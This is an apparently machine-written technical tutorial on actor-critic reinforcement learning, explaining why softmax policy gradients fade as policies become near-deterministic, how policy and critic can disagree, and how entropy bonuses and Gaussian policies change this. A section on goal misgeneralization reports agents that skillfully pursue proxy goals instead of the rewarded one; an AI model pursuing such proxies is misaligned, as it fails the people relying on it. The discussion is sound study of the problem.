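# Vanishing advantages in near-deterministic policies, and how policy and critic come apart

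## Policies, critics and advantages

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by letting it act in an environment and giving it numerical rewards. Actor-critic methods are reinforcement learning algorithms in which the agent learns a policy and a critic together. The policy (or actor) gives each action a probability in each situation. The critic predicts how much reward will follow. Training makes an action more probable if it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less probable if it turns out worse.

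Late in training, the policy often becomes near-deterministic, giving one action almost all the probability in most of the situations it encounters. The signal that trains the policy can then fade while the critic still has errors to correct. This follows from the mathematics, but it is harder to say whether it matters for behavior. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a game-playing agent whose policy took it straight past the spot that its own critic rated highest. One possible explanation is that the policy stopped learning early and kept the behavior it had learned by then, while the critic kept learning.

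### A corridor with a coin

An agent moves along a corridor of four squares, numbered from left to right, with a coin on square 4. It can step left or right. Stepping left from square 1 leaves it where it is. Stepping onto square 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and no other step gives a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) introduces the basic quantities with a one-dimensional world much like this one.

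The state, s, is the agent's situation, here the number of its square. The action, a, is left or right. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks directly from square 2 to the coin earns a return of 0.9, and a detour earns less. The discount makes the direct route better. With γ = 1, every route that eventually reaches the coin has a return of 1, so no step is better than any other.

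V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent follows its current policy. Q(s,a), the action value, is the return to expect if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy after that. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose the policy steps right 80% of the time in every square. With γ = 0.9 the exact values, to two decimals, are these:

| Square | V | Q, right | Q, left | Advantage, right | Advantage, left |
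|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.64 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.64 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.73 | +0.05 | −0.22 |

Stepping right is the correct move everywhere, but its advantage is small because V is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. With the same weights, the advantages in any state average to zero. When the policy takes one action nearly every time, that action's value is close to V, so its advantage is close to zero however good the action is.

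V and Q depend on the policy as well as the corridor. If the policy changes to stepping right every time, V for square 2 rises from 0.81 to 0.90, even though the corridor is the same. The values the critic is trying to estimate therefore keep changing for as long as the policy does.

### Logits, softmax and entropy

A neural network does not usually output probabilities directly. For each action it outputs a real number, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

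π(a|s) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and z(a) is that action's logit. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. In the corridor, a gap of about 1.4 between right and left gives the 80% policy, and a gap of about 4.6 gives 99%. No finite gap gives exactly 100%, so the policy is called "near-deterministic".

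Entropy measures how spread out the policy's action probabilities are. It is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is 0.69 for an even choice between two actions, 0.50 for the 80% policy and 0.06 for the 99% policy. Many implementations add an entropy bonus, a term that increases with entropy, to the policy's objective so that the agent keeps trying alternatives.

### The two training rules

The agent does not know any of the numbers in the table. It has to estimate them from experience, and it does so by comparing the critic's prediction with a target, y. One possible target is the return that the agent actually observed by the end of the episode. That is accurate on average but noisy, and it is available only once the episode is over. The alternative is a bootstrapped target, which takes the reward just received and adds the critic's own discounted prediction for the next state s′:

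y = r + γV(s′)

A bootstrapped target is available after a single step and is less noisy than the full observed return, but it includes the critic's errors. Blends of the two use several observed rewards, then the critic's estimate for the rest.

Call the gap between target and prediction δ = y − V(s). In the basic algorithm that Murphy presents, advantage actor-critic, this one number drives both updates. Write θ for the policy's parameters, w for the critic's, α and β for the step sizes, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters in question:

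Policy: θ ← θ + α · δ · ∇ log π(a|s)

Critic: w ← w + β · δ · ∇V(s)

(Murphy's version of the policy's rule has one more factor, which discounts updates from later steps.)

Suppose the critic predicts 0.6 for square 2 and 0.9 for square 3, and the agent steps right from 2 to 3. The reward is 0, the target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and δ is 0.21. The critic's rule raises the prediction for square 2 toward 0.81. The policy's rule uses the same 0.21 as an estimate of the advantage of stepping right, and makes that step more probable in square 2. If δ had been negative, the prediction would have fallen and the step would have become less probable.

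The critic's rule is ordinary gradient descent on half the squared gap, (y − V(s))²/2, with the target y held fixed. The policy's rule needs more justification, since nobody tells the agent what the right action was. It rests on the policy gradient theorem, by which the gradient of the expected return is proportional to the average of Q(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s) over the states and actions that the policy visits. Replacing Q with the advantage subtracts V(s), which is the same for every action in a state. This does not change the average, because the sum of ∇ log π(a|s) over actions, weighted by their probabilities, is the gradient of the sum of the probabilities, which is always 1 and so has zero gradient. The subtraction does reduce noise. In square 3 every action has a high Q, and without the subtraction the agent would reinforce whichever step it happened to take.

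Bista (2026) warns in *Reinforcement Learning* that the policy update must treat the advantage estimate as a constant. If the gradient also flows through the value estimate, the baseline becomes an unintended part of the policy's objective. Bista lists this as a common implementation bug.

The policy and critic update rules share δ but multiply it by different factors. The critic's factor is ∇V(s), which does not contain the policy's probabilities. The policy's factor does contain them, and the average policy update shrinks as they approach 0 and 1.

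Both rules use on-policy data, meaning steps that the current policy took. (Off-policy methods can also learn from old data or from another agent's.) The policy therefore influences much of what it and the critic can learn. An agent that steps right 99% of the time steps left from square 2 about once in a hundred visits, so it gets almost no fresh evidence about what happens when it does. The critic likewise trains only on states that the policy reaches, so its output for any other state is extrapolation.

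### PPO, and networks that share layers

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, an actor-critic algorithm that collects a batch of steps with the current policy, estimates an advantage for each one, and reuses the batch for several rounds of updates. For each action in the batch, PPO computes the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a set band. The best-scoring setting in the paper's tests used a band of 0.8 to 1.2. The objective can also include the critic's squared error and an entropy bonus, each with its own weight.

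Whether those weights matter depends on the architecture. Policy and critic often share a trunk, a stack of layers that turns the observation into features, with one output on top for the logits and another for the value. A feature is anything the network computes from its input and can act on, such as "coin nearby" or "wall ahead". Both gradients update the trunk's parameters, so, as Bista notes, a dominant critic loss can leave the features good for predicting returns but poor for choosing actions. If the policy and critic are separate networks, each gradient changes only its own network's features. Schulman and colleagues used separate networks, and no entropy bonus, when they compared versions of PPO on simulated robots, so an agent trained with PPO may have either arrangement.

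Whether the policy and critic share a network changes what their features contain. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated video games, and compared shared with separate networks. Separation reduced the information about which training level the agent was playing by 20% in the policy's features and increased it by 35% in the critic's. It also increased the information that identifies the action taken between two consecutive observations by 23% in the policy's features and reduced it by 48% in the critic's. They took these measurements at the end of training, so we can't tell from them when the two sets of features began to differ.

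### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues define it as acting in a goal-directed way while earning low reward in the new environment. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent be capable of the intended task there, and they extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Their definition concerns only behavior, so the system need not represent a goal internally. One of their agents learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner skillfully and was penalized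 repeatedly, even though the reward function had been correct throughout. This can happen when the agent learns to follow a proxy, a feature or goal that accompanies reward in training but may not do so elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the failure can occur when training only approximately maximizes expected return, the usual objective.

An agent can misgeneralize without its policy and critic disagreeing. Suppose the agent sees the corridor as an image, and the coin always lies at the right-hand end during training. The agent is then started in the middle of a corridor with the coin at the left. If it moves right until it reaches a bare wall, it has misgeneralized. Its critic may also give the highest values to squares near the right-hand wall, in which case the policy and critic agree, though both are wrong. If the critic instead responds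 to the coin and gives higher values to the squares on the left, the policy and critic disagree, because the policy steers toward states that the critic values less than others within reach.

### A hypothesis in four links

The proposed route from a fading gradient to this kind of disagreement has four links.

1. As the policy becomes near-deterministic, its gradient fades.
2. The critic's gradient does not fade with it, and the critic goes on learning.
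3. The policy's features therefore stay roughly as they were early in training.
4. Off-distribution, in situations unlike those of training, the policy acts on its early features and the critic responds to its later ones, and the two disagree.

Only the vanishing of advantages has a mathematical proof, and that proof holds only under certain conditions. The rest is a hypothesis about what trained networks do, and any part of it could be wrong even if the others are right.

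The policy's gradient may stay large because the policy never becomes near-deterministic. A strong entropy bonus is enough to prevent it.

The critic may also have nothing left to learn. In the corridor, once the policy always steps right, the critic has only three values to learn, and δ is zero at every step once they are correct. In a stochastic environment δ keeps fluctuating, but if the predictions are already correct on average, the fluctuations are noise and the critic does not improve. The critic can therefore keep improving after the policy settles only if its predictions still have real errors at that point.

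With a shared trunk, the critic's gradient can keep changing the features that the policy's output depends on, so a faded policy gradient would not freeze them. Where early features persist, something other than a vanished gradient may be the cause. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained PPO agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, then trained copies of them to reach another. The second round gave the policy something new to learn, yet preferences for the first object's color or shape often survived it, even when the second object had neither. Finding early features in a finished policy is therefore weak evidence that its gradient had vanished.

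Finally, frozen features don't always lead to disagreement between policy and critic. If both learned the same proxy early on, and nothing in training led the critic to drop it, they will agree in new situations however little the policy has learned since. Disagreement can also arise without freezing, because picking actions and predicting returns are different functions to learn. Langosco and colleagues attribute the disagreement in their own case to different inductive biases in policy and critic, meaning different tendencies to learn one solution among several that fit the training data equally well. That explanation would hold even if the policy's gradient had never faded.

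## Why a softmax policy's gradient fades as it becomes near-deterministic

In square 2 of the corridor, stepping right is worth 0.21 more than stepping left, but its advantage is only 0.04 because the average it is compared with already gives stepping right 80% of the weight.

### The advantage identity

To see how much of the gap survives, split V(s) into the part that comes from action a and the part that comes from everything else:

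V(s) = π(a|s) Q(s,a) + (1 − π(a|s)) Q̄(s,¬a)

Here Q̄(s,¬a) is the average value of the other actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each of them. Subtracting this from Q(s,a) gives the identity:

A(s,a) = (1 − π(a|s)) × (Q(s,a) − Q̄(s,¬a))

In square 2, the advantage is 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.04 for stepping right and 0.8 × (−0.21) = −0.17 for stepping left, as in the table for the corridor. With more than two actions, the average over the other actions' values must be weighted by how often the policy takes them. Suppose three actions have values 1, 0.5 and 0, and the policy takes them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. The weighted average of the last two is 0.45, so the first action's advantage is 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055. An unweighted average would wrongly give 0.075. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) proves a more general version for agents whose features leave out part of the state.

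The second factor can't be larger than the spread of action values in that state, so the favored action's advantage goes to zero as its probability goes to one, but a rare action's advantage does not. If the policy steps right 99% of the time and the gap stays at 0.21, the advantage is 0.002 for stepping right and −0.208 for stepping left, but the agent steps left only once in a hundred visits on average.

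The gradient combines the two effects. For a single decision, the derivative of the expected return J with respect to an action's logit is

∂J/∂z(a) = π(a|s) A(s,a)

With many states, the right-hand side also has a factor for how often the policy visits the state. The favored action has a probability near one and an advantage near zero. The other actions may have large advantages, but their probabilities are near zero. Each component of the gradient therefore contains a factor close to zero, so any nearly deterministic softmax policy has gradients close to zero, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) points out.

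The softmax causes this fading whether the agent uses advantages or raw action values. Subtracting V(s) leaves the average gradient unchanged, so only the individual updates would differ if the agent used raw action values. If both actions have positive values, as in square 2, each frequent step right would push the policy slightly toward stepping right, and each rare step left would push it much harder toward stepping left. These pushes would average out to the same small gradient.

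### The two-action case

With two actions, the policy depends on one number, the logit difference z. Let p be the probability of the favored action and Δ the amount by which its value exceeds the other's. The identity gives the favored action an advantage of (1−p)Δ and the rare one an advantage of −pΔ. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 1−p for the favored action and −p for the rare one. Multiply each advantage by its derivative, then weight by how often the action occurs:

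- Favored action: p × (1−p)Δ × (1−p) = p(1−p)²Δ
- Rare action: (1−p) × (−pΔ) × (−p) = p²(1−p)Δ

The sum is p(1−p)Δ, and the rare action contributes a fraction p of it. At p = 0.99, 99% of the expected gradient comes from 1% of the samples. Each sample of the favored action contributes 0.0001Δ, compared with 0.98Δ for each sample of the rare action.

This makes learning intermittent. If a batch contains 100 visits to the state and p is 0.99, there is a 37% chance that the rare action never occurs, and the batch then produces only about a hundredth of the expected update. At p = 0.999, that chance rises to 90%.

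The factor p(1−p) also limits how much the policy responds to the critic, but it does not appear in the critic's own update. If the critic's V(s) is too high, every advantage in that state is too low by the same amount, which does not affect the average gradient. An error in the critic's prediction for one of the next states does not cancel, because with a bootstrapped target it changes the estimated gap between the actions. Suppose correcting such an error raises the estimated gap by 0.1. The policy's gradient then rises by 0.025 at p = 0.5 and by about 0.001 at p = 0.99.

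### A small gradient and an uninformative gradient

The expected gradient is 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. A step size 25 times larger would offset this, but whether that fixes the problem depends on how the noise changes as p increases.

Let ν be the standard deviation of the noise in each observed return. The noise enters the update through the same two derivatives, 1−p and −p, so its variance per sample is

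ν² [p(1−p)² + (1−p)p²] = ν² p(1−p)

The signal-to-noise ratio is the expected gradient divided by the noise's standard deviation, which comes to √(p(1−p)) Δ/ν. (Chance also decides which action the agent takes. But with exact values and no noise in the returns, every sample would push z in the right direction, so that kind of variation can't mislead the policy about which action is better.)

| Favored action's probability | Expected gradient | Signal-to-noise ratio per sample | Samples needed, relative to p = 0.5 |
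|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25Δ | 0.50 Δ/ν | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09Δ | 0.30 Δ/ν | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099Δ | 0.10 Δ/ν | 25 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010Δ | 0.03 Δ/ν | 250 |

Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.99 the signal shrinks by a factor of 25 and the noise by a factor of 5. A larger step size can restore the size of the expected update, but it magnifies the noise as well, leaving updates five times as noisy as they were at p = 0.5. Only more data restores the reliability. With Δ = 0.2 and ν = 1, an estimate whose signal is twice its noise takes 400 visits to the state at p = 0.5 and about 10,000 at p = 0.99. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, models the process in continuous time and has the same ratio of signal to noise in the two-action case. (A bandit is a problem with a single state, where the agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward.)

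The gradient of a near-deterministic policy is small and carries little information, though more than its size suggests. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that the noise term in an update shrinks at the same order as the expected progress, so a constant step size is enough to keep the noise from dominating. In the two-action case, for example, expected progress is proportional to the square of the gradient, and so to [p(1−p)]². The harm from noise is proportional to its variance times the curvature of the objective, each of which contains one factor of p(1−p). The ratio of harm to progress therefore settles at a constant as p approaches 1.

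In the limiting case, where the policy puts all its probability on one action, both the expected update and its variance are zero (Garg, Tosatto et al., 2021, *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*). The policy then stops changing, because even sampling noise can't move it.

### How long certainty takes

If the step size α is small, the logit difference follows a simple differential equation:

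dz/dt = αΔ p(1−p)

Starting from p = 0.5, where z = 0, the solution is

αΔt = 2z + e^z − e^(−z)

To reach p = 0.9 the logit difference has to be 2.2, which takes about 13 units of αΔt. Reaching 0.99 takes 108 units and reaching 0.999 takes 1,013. With a step size of 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, one unit is 50 updates, so the policy gets to 90% in about 660 updates, to 99% in 5,400 and to 99.9% in 50,600. (These times treat z as a single parameter. If each action has its own logit, both move, the difference changes twice as fast, and the times halve.)

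For large z, the term e^z dominates, so the logit difference z grows like the logarithm of time t. Since 1−p is roughly e^(−z), it falls like 1/t. Each further tenfold reduction in 1−p takes about ten times as long as the last. A softmax policy therefore becomes near-deterministic fairly quickly and then almost stops changing.

The policy still loses (1−p)Δ in reward, or about 1/(αt), by taking the worse action. This loss doesn't depend on the gap, because a smaller gap slows learning and reduces the loss from each mistake in the same proportion. As long as the favored action is the better one, the policy loses very little reward because of the fading gradient.

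### When the favored action is wrong

The factor p(1−p) is symmetric, so the gradient is also small when the better action is improbable. If that action has probability 0.01, its advantage is 0.99Δ, nearly the whole gap, but the expected gradient is again 0.0099Δ. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 108 units, the same as raising it from 0.5 to 0.99. Starting from 0.001, it takes 1,013. In the meantime, the policy loses almost the full Δ at every step.

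Garg and colleagues tested this on a bandit with three actions. One action had an average reward of 1 and the others 0, with noise of standard deviation 1. They started the policy with a logit lead of 10 for one of the worthless actions, which gave the good action a probability of about 1 in 22,000. In 1,000 steps, the policy learned nothing with either the standard update or one that used the exact expected gradient. This is expected, since an agent with that policy has less than a 5% chance of trying the good action even once in 1,000 steps.

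The proposed remedy has the same average as the standard update but changes only the logit of the action that the agent took. Near a corner (a policy with almost all its probability on one action), reward noise moves that logit up and down at random until the policy becomes random enough to sample other actions. This worked when the rewards were noisy, but no method escaped the corner without that noise. An over-optimistic critic also helped the remedy, because it made every outcome look worse than expected and so pushed the policy back toward equal probabilities.

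A policy can also reach this position without an artificial start. Garg and colleagues trained actor-critic agents on MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and swapped the left and right actions halfway through training. With the settings that had performed best before the swap, agents using the standard update never recovered, but agents using their modified update, which had performed about equally well before the swap, did.

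Noise alone can also lead a policy to the wrong action. Lattimore analyzes a bandit with one best action, one that is slightly worse, and many that are much worse. Probability quickly shifts from the bad actions to the two good ones. Unless the step size is very small, of the order of Δ² (where Δ is the gap between the two good actions), one of the two, more or less at random, has nearly all the probability by the time the bad actions are negligible. If it is the wrong one, the policy is left with a two-action problem in which the best action starts with very little probability, and Lattimore proves that its total loss can then grow in proportion to time. With only two actions from the start, a step size just under Δ would have been small enough.

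With three or more actions, the policy can move toward a suboptimal action even when its gradients are exact. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, in which the policy begins with 94% on the worst action. If the best action has 5% and the middle one 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. If those two probabilities are swapped, it takes more than 7,000. In the second case the best action has the larger advantage, 0.85 against 0.75, but the middle action is five times as probable, so its logit rises more than four times as fast. The policy becomes confident in the middle action and then has to shift that probability to the best one.

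*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) calls the mechanism self-trapping. With the same three rewards and action probabilities of 0.001, 0.98 and 0.019, the average reward is 0.885. The middle action's reward of 0.9 is above that average only because the policy still sometimes takes the worst action, so its advantage is 0.015. Since its probability is close to one, its logit grows at nearly 0.015 per unit of time. The best action has an advantage of 0.115 but a probability of only 0.001, so its logit grows at about 0.0001. The gap between the two logits widens until the policy almost never takes the worst action. This can't happen with two actions, because only the better one can have a positive advantage.

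Mei and Osband's modified update weights each term by a function of its advantage times its surprisal (the negative logarithm of the action's probability). In its limiting form, the update discards every term with a negative advantage, so bad actions can no longer raise the probability of a mediocre one. They prove that the time to leave the neighborhood of a wrong corner then grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the wrong action's probability to the best action's, provided that the best action has a fair share of the remaining probability.

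That removes the backward push, but much of the fading remains. The paper's time bound also has 1 minus the wrong action's probability in its denominator, so it is still about ten times longer when that probability is 99.9% than when it is 99%. With only two actions, there are no bad actions to discard, and the paper's formulas give the modified update almost the same speed as the ordinary gradient when the policy is nearly certain of the wrong action. In a case constructed in the paper, where states share parameters, the modified update settles on a suboptimal policy. But in tests with a neural network that classified handwritten digits for reward, it recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary gradient.

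### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Softmax policy gradient still provably converges to the optimal policy in the tabular case, where every action in every state has its own logit. Agarwal and colleagues proved this assuming exact gradients, a sufficiently small step size and a starting distribution that gives every state some probability. The proof is difficult because the gradient can approach zero while the policy is still suboptimal, if the better actions have become rare. They ruled out convergence to such a policy by tracking how the logits grow, but their theorem gives no convergence rate. They conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states.

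Mei and colleagues prove that, for a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 2/5, the expected reward lost after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. They also prove that, for any constant step size up to 1, the loss is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap in expected reward between the best and second-best actions, so the loss can't shrink faster than 1/t. Similar bounds hold for problems with many states.

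The bound accounts for the wrong corners through the constant c. The proof uses the fact that the size of the gradient is at least the best action's probability times the reward that the policy is losing. The gradient can therefore be tiny only if the policy is losing very little reward or the best action has become rare. In the first case, c can be large and the bound is useful. In the second, c² might be one in a million, so the guarantee takes effect only after millions of updates. *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) named the slow convergence "softmax damping" and the sensitivity to where training starts the "softmax gravity well".

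A bad start isn't necessary for extreme slowness. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a problem with at most three actions per state, exact gradients and a policy that begins by choosing evenly among its actions. The number of updates it needs is at least

(constant/η) × |S|^(2^(constant/(1−γ)))

where η is the step size, |S| the number of states and γ the discount factor. The exponent itself grows exponentially with the horizon 1/(1−γ).

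The states form a chain. In each one, the agent can take an immediate payoff of about 0.5 or continue along the chain for a return close to 1. Continuing is worthwhile only if the policy already acts well in later states. At first it doesn't, so the immediate payoff is better for the current policy, and the gradient correctly makes continuing less probable. By the time the policy acts well in the later states, continuing has become so rare that making it likely again takes a very long time, which in turn delays learning in earlier states. Li and colleagues show that the time each state needs is at least about the time needed by the state two places further on, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, a delay of 100 updates grows to 1,000, then 32,000, then 5.6 million with each move two states back.

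The problem is deliberately hard, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training runs behave this way. But the mechanism matters for actor-critic agents in general, because it doesn't require any mistake. The gap Δ between two actions depends on what the policy does afterwards, and it can change sign after the policy has become confident. The two-action calculation misses this because it holds the gap fixed.

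The fading also helps in one sense. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) considers how fast an algorithm would commit to an action if it never tried any other. For softmax policy gradient, 1−p falls like 1/t. The paper proves that an algorithm must commit slowly to bad actions to find the best policy with certainty, and that some faster methods can fail because they commit too quickly. *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that the 1/t limit holds for any constant step size, however large. Since the sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, the agent will keep trying other actions forever, though rarely. If the chance of another action at step t is 1/t, the agent can expect to try one about seven times between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000.

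These results mostly cover policies that store a separate logit for each action in each state, whereas trained agents use neural networks. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the convergence guarantee to bandits whose logits are linear functions of given features, under conditions on those features. In a deep network, the gradient on a parameter is the gradient on each logit times that logit's sensitivity to the parameter, summed over logits and states. The factor p(1−p) is still present in every state, but the sum fades only if the policy is near-deterministic in most of the states it visits. A few states where the policy is still far from deterministic can keep changing the parameters they share with all the other states.

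The reverse inference is also unsafe, since a small gradient doesn't show that a policy is near-deterministic. Agarwal and colleagues describe a long chain with a reward only at the far end. If the policy moves toward the reward less than a quarter of the time in each state, the gradient is exponentially small in the length of the chain. This policy may be choosing almost at random. Its gradient is small because it hardly ever reaches the reward. (They prove this for a policy whose parameters are the probabilities themselves, so the softmax plays no part in it.)

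All of this concerns softmax policies that follow the ordinary gradient; Gaussian policies, natural gradients and advantage normalization can each change the result.

### Where an entropy bonus stops the policy

In the two-action case, an entropy bonus with weight τ changes the gradient on the logit difference to

p(1−p)(Δ − τz)

The bonus pulls z back toward zero with a strength proportional to z, and the two forces balance at z = Δ/τ. This agrees with Mei and colleagues, who show that the best policy for a bandit with an entropy bonus is the softmax of the rewards divided by τ. With many states, the action values must also include the entropy the policy will collect later.

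How much difference the bonus makes depends on its size relative to the gap. For Δ = 0.2, about the gap in square 2 of the corridor, the balance points are these:

| Entropy weight τ | Logit difference at balance | Favored action's probability | p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |

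The expected gradient is zero at each of these points because the policy has reached the optimum of its new objective. If the gap then changes, the gradient changes by p(1−p) times as much, so the policy with τ = 0.1 responds about 2,000 times as strongly as the one with τ = 0.02. But the policy with τ = 0.1 also takes the worse action 12% of the time.

With τ = 0.01, the policy would in practice never reach its balance point, a logit difference of 20. Getting there would take nearly 500 million units of αΔt without any bonus, and the bonus slows the approach. At p = 0.99 the logit difference is 4.6, so the bonus reduces the net force from 0.2 to 0.154, and the policy becomes near-deterministic only slightly later than it would without the bonus. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the balance point as dividing τ by ten, so an entropy weight means little unless we know the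 scale of the rewards. Since Δ differs between states, the same weight can keep the policy far from deterministic in some states while it becomes near-deterministic in others.

The bonus speeds up convergence to the optimum of the objective that includes it. Mei and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks exponentially with time instead of like 1/t, and *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends this kind of result past the tabular case. But the rate in Mei and colleagues' bandit proof depends on the lowest probability any action has during training. When τ is small, that probability is tiny, so the exponential rate is slow.

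An entropy bonus also does little for a policy that is already stuck, because the bonus's gradient is multiplied by p(1−p) too. At p = 0.999, its pull on z is only 0.007τ. Agarwal and colleagues analyze a stronger alternative, a log barrier, which penalizes the policy by the average negative logarithm of its action probabilities. With two actions and a weight of λ, its pull on z is λ(p − 0.5), which is 0.499λ at p = 0.999 and doesn't fade as p approaches 1. Garg and colleagues tried the ordinary entropy bonus on MountainCar and a second control task, again swapping the actions halfway through. It didn't seem to improve the standard update's performance on either task.

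## Settings in which a near-deterministic policy still receives large updates

A softmax policy learns more slowly as it becomes more confident, because the favored action's advantage and its score, ∇ log π(a|s), both shrink. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) also finds this slowdown. A near-deterministic policy can still receive large updates with some other kinds of policy, ways of scaling the update, or objectives, though those updates may be mostly noise.

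### Gaussian policies for continuous actions

When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, the policy usually outputs a mean μ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

a = μ + σw, where w is a standard normal random number

Such a policy is near-deterministic when σ is small. Its score with respect to the mean is w/σ, which grows as σ shrinks.

Suppose steering at angle a has value Q(a) = −(a − 1)², which is highest at a = 1, and the policy's mean angle is 0.8. With σ = 0.1, an action one standard deviation above the mean has an advantage of 0.04 and a score of 10. With σ = 0.01, the advantage falls to 0.004 and the score rises to 100. Their product is 0.4 in both cases, which is the slope of Q at the mean.

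In general, for small σ the advantage is about σw Q′(μ). Multiplying by the score gives w² Q′(μ), and since w² averages 1, the expected gradient is about Q′(μ). Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, derive the limit for policies with many states and parameters:

∇J ∝ average over states of ∇μ(s) · ∂Q(s,a)/∂a, evaluated at a = μ(s)

This is the deterministic policy gradient, the basis of the algorithms in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2014). It goes to zero when the mean reaches a peak of Q, but it doesn't shrink just because the policy is nearly deterministic. A policy that is nearly certain to choose a bad angle, say 0.2, has an expected gradient of 1.6, four times as large as at 0.8. A softmax policy that was nearly certain to choose the same bad angle would have an expected gradient close to zero.

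The argument holds only if Q has a nonzero slope at the policy's mean. Na and Lee test a one-state task where the reward is 1 if the action falls in a narrow interval around 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If that interval runs from 0.45 to 0.55 and the policy's mean is 0, the expected gradient is 0.18 with σ = 0.3 but only 0.00016 with σ = 0.1. A Gaussian policy can get stuck on this task much as a softmax policy does, because it rarely samples a rewarded action.

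Even where Q is smooth, the noise is a problem. The score multiplies whatever noise there is in the return, so noise with standard deviation ν adds a variance of ν²/σ² to each sample of the gradient. The signal-to-noise ratio per sample, counting only this noise, is

σ |Q′(μ)| / ν

For the two-action softmax policy the ratio was √(p(1−p)) Δ/ν, where √(p(1−p)) is the standard deviation of the choice between the two actions. In both cases, a sample's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the standard deviation of the policy's actions. With a slope of 1 and ν = 1, the Gaussian policy needs 16 samples at σ = 0.5 and 1,600 at σ = 0.05 for the signal in its gradient estimate to be twice the noise. As the policy becomes more deterministic, the Gaussian policy's expected gradient stays the same size while the noise grows, whereas the softmax policy's expected gradient shrinks.

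An error of e in the critic's V(s) adds e²/σ² to the gradient's variance, so its effect also grows as σ shrinks. For the softmax policy, the corresponding term is e²p(1−p), which goes to zero as the policy becomes deterministic. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) has the same 1/σ² factor in its expression for the gradient's variance in stochastic environments, and states that the variance grows without bound as the time between decisions goes to zero.

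In *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) study agents that train with a fixed amount of noise, σ, and then switch it off. Their upper bound on the number of training samples needed grows like 1/σ⁴, or like 1/σ² if the environment is smooth enough. Cutting σ tenfold therefore raises the bound by a factor of 10,000, or 100 in the smooth case. A larger σ lowers the bound, but the policy that is best with noise may be worse without it, by an amount proportional to σ.

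Many agents also learn σ, and its gradient does fade. For small σ, the expected gradient on log σ is about σ² Q″(μ). This is negative near a peak of Q, so σ shrinks, but more and more slowly, roughly as 1/√t. Eventually the policy's spread almost stops changing, while its mean can still move.

At σ = 0 the advantage still has a slope with respect to the action, but the agent can't measure it from its own behavior, because a deterministic policy's action has an advantage of exactly zero in every state. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) points out that the agent has to take other actions to estimate how the advantage varies. Deterministic-gradient methods therefore collect data with a noisier policy than the one they train. They also use a critic that takes the action as an input, Q(s,a), and move the policy along that critic's slope.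 Murphy describes this as a version of Q-learning for continuous actions.

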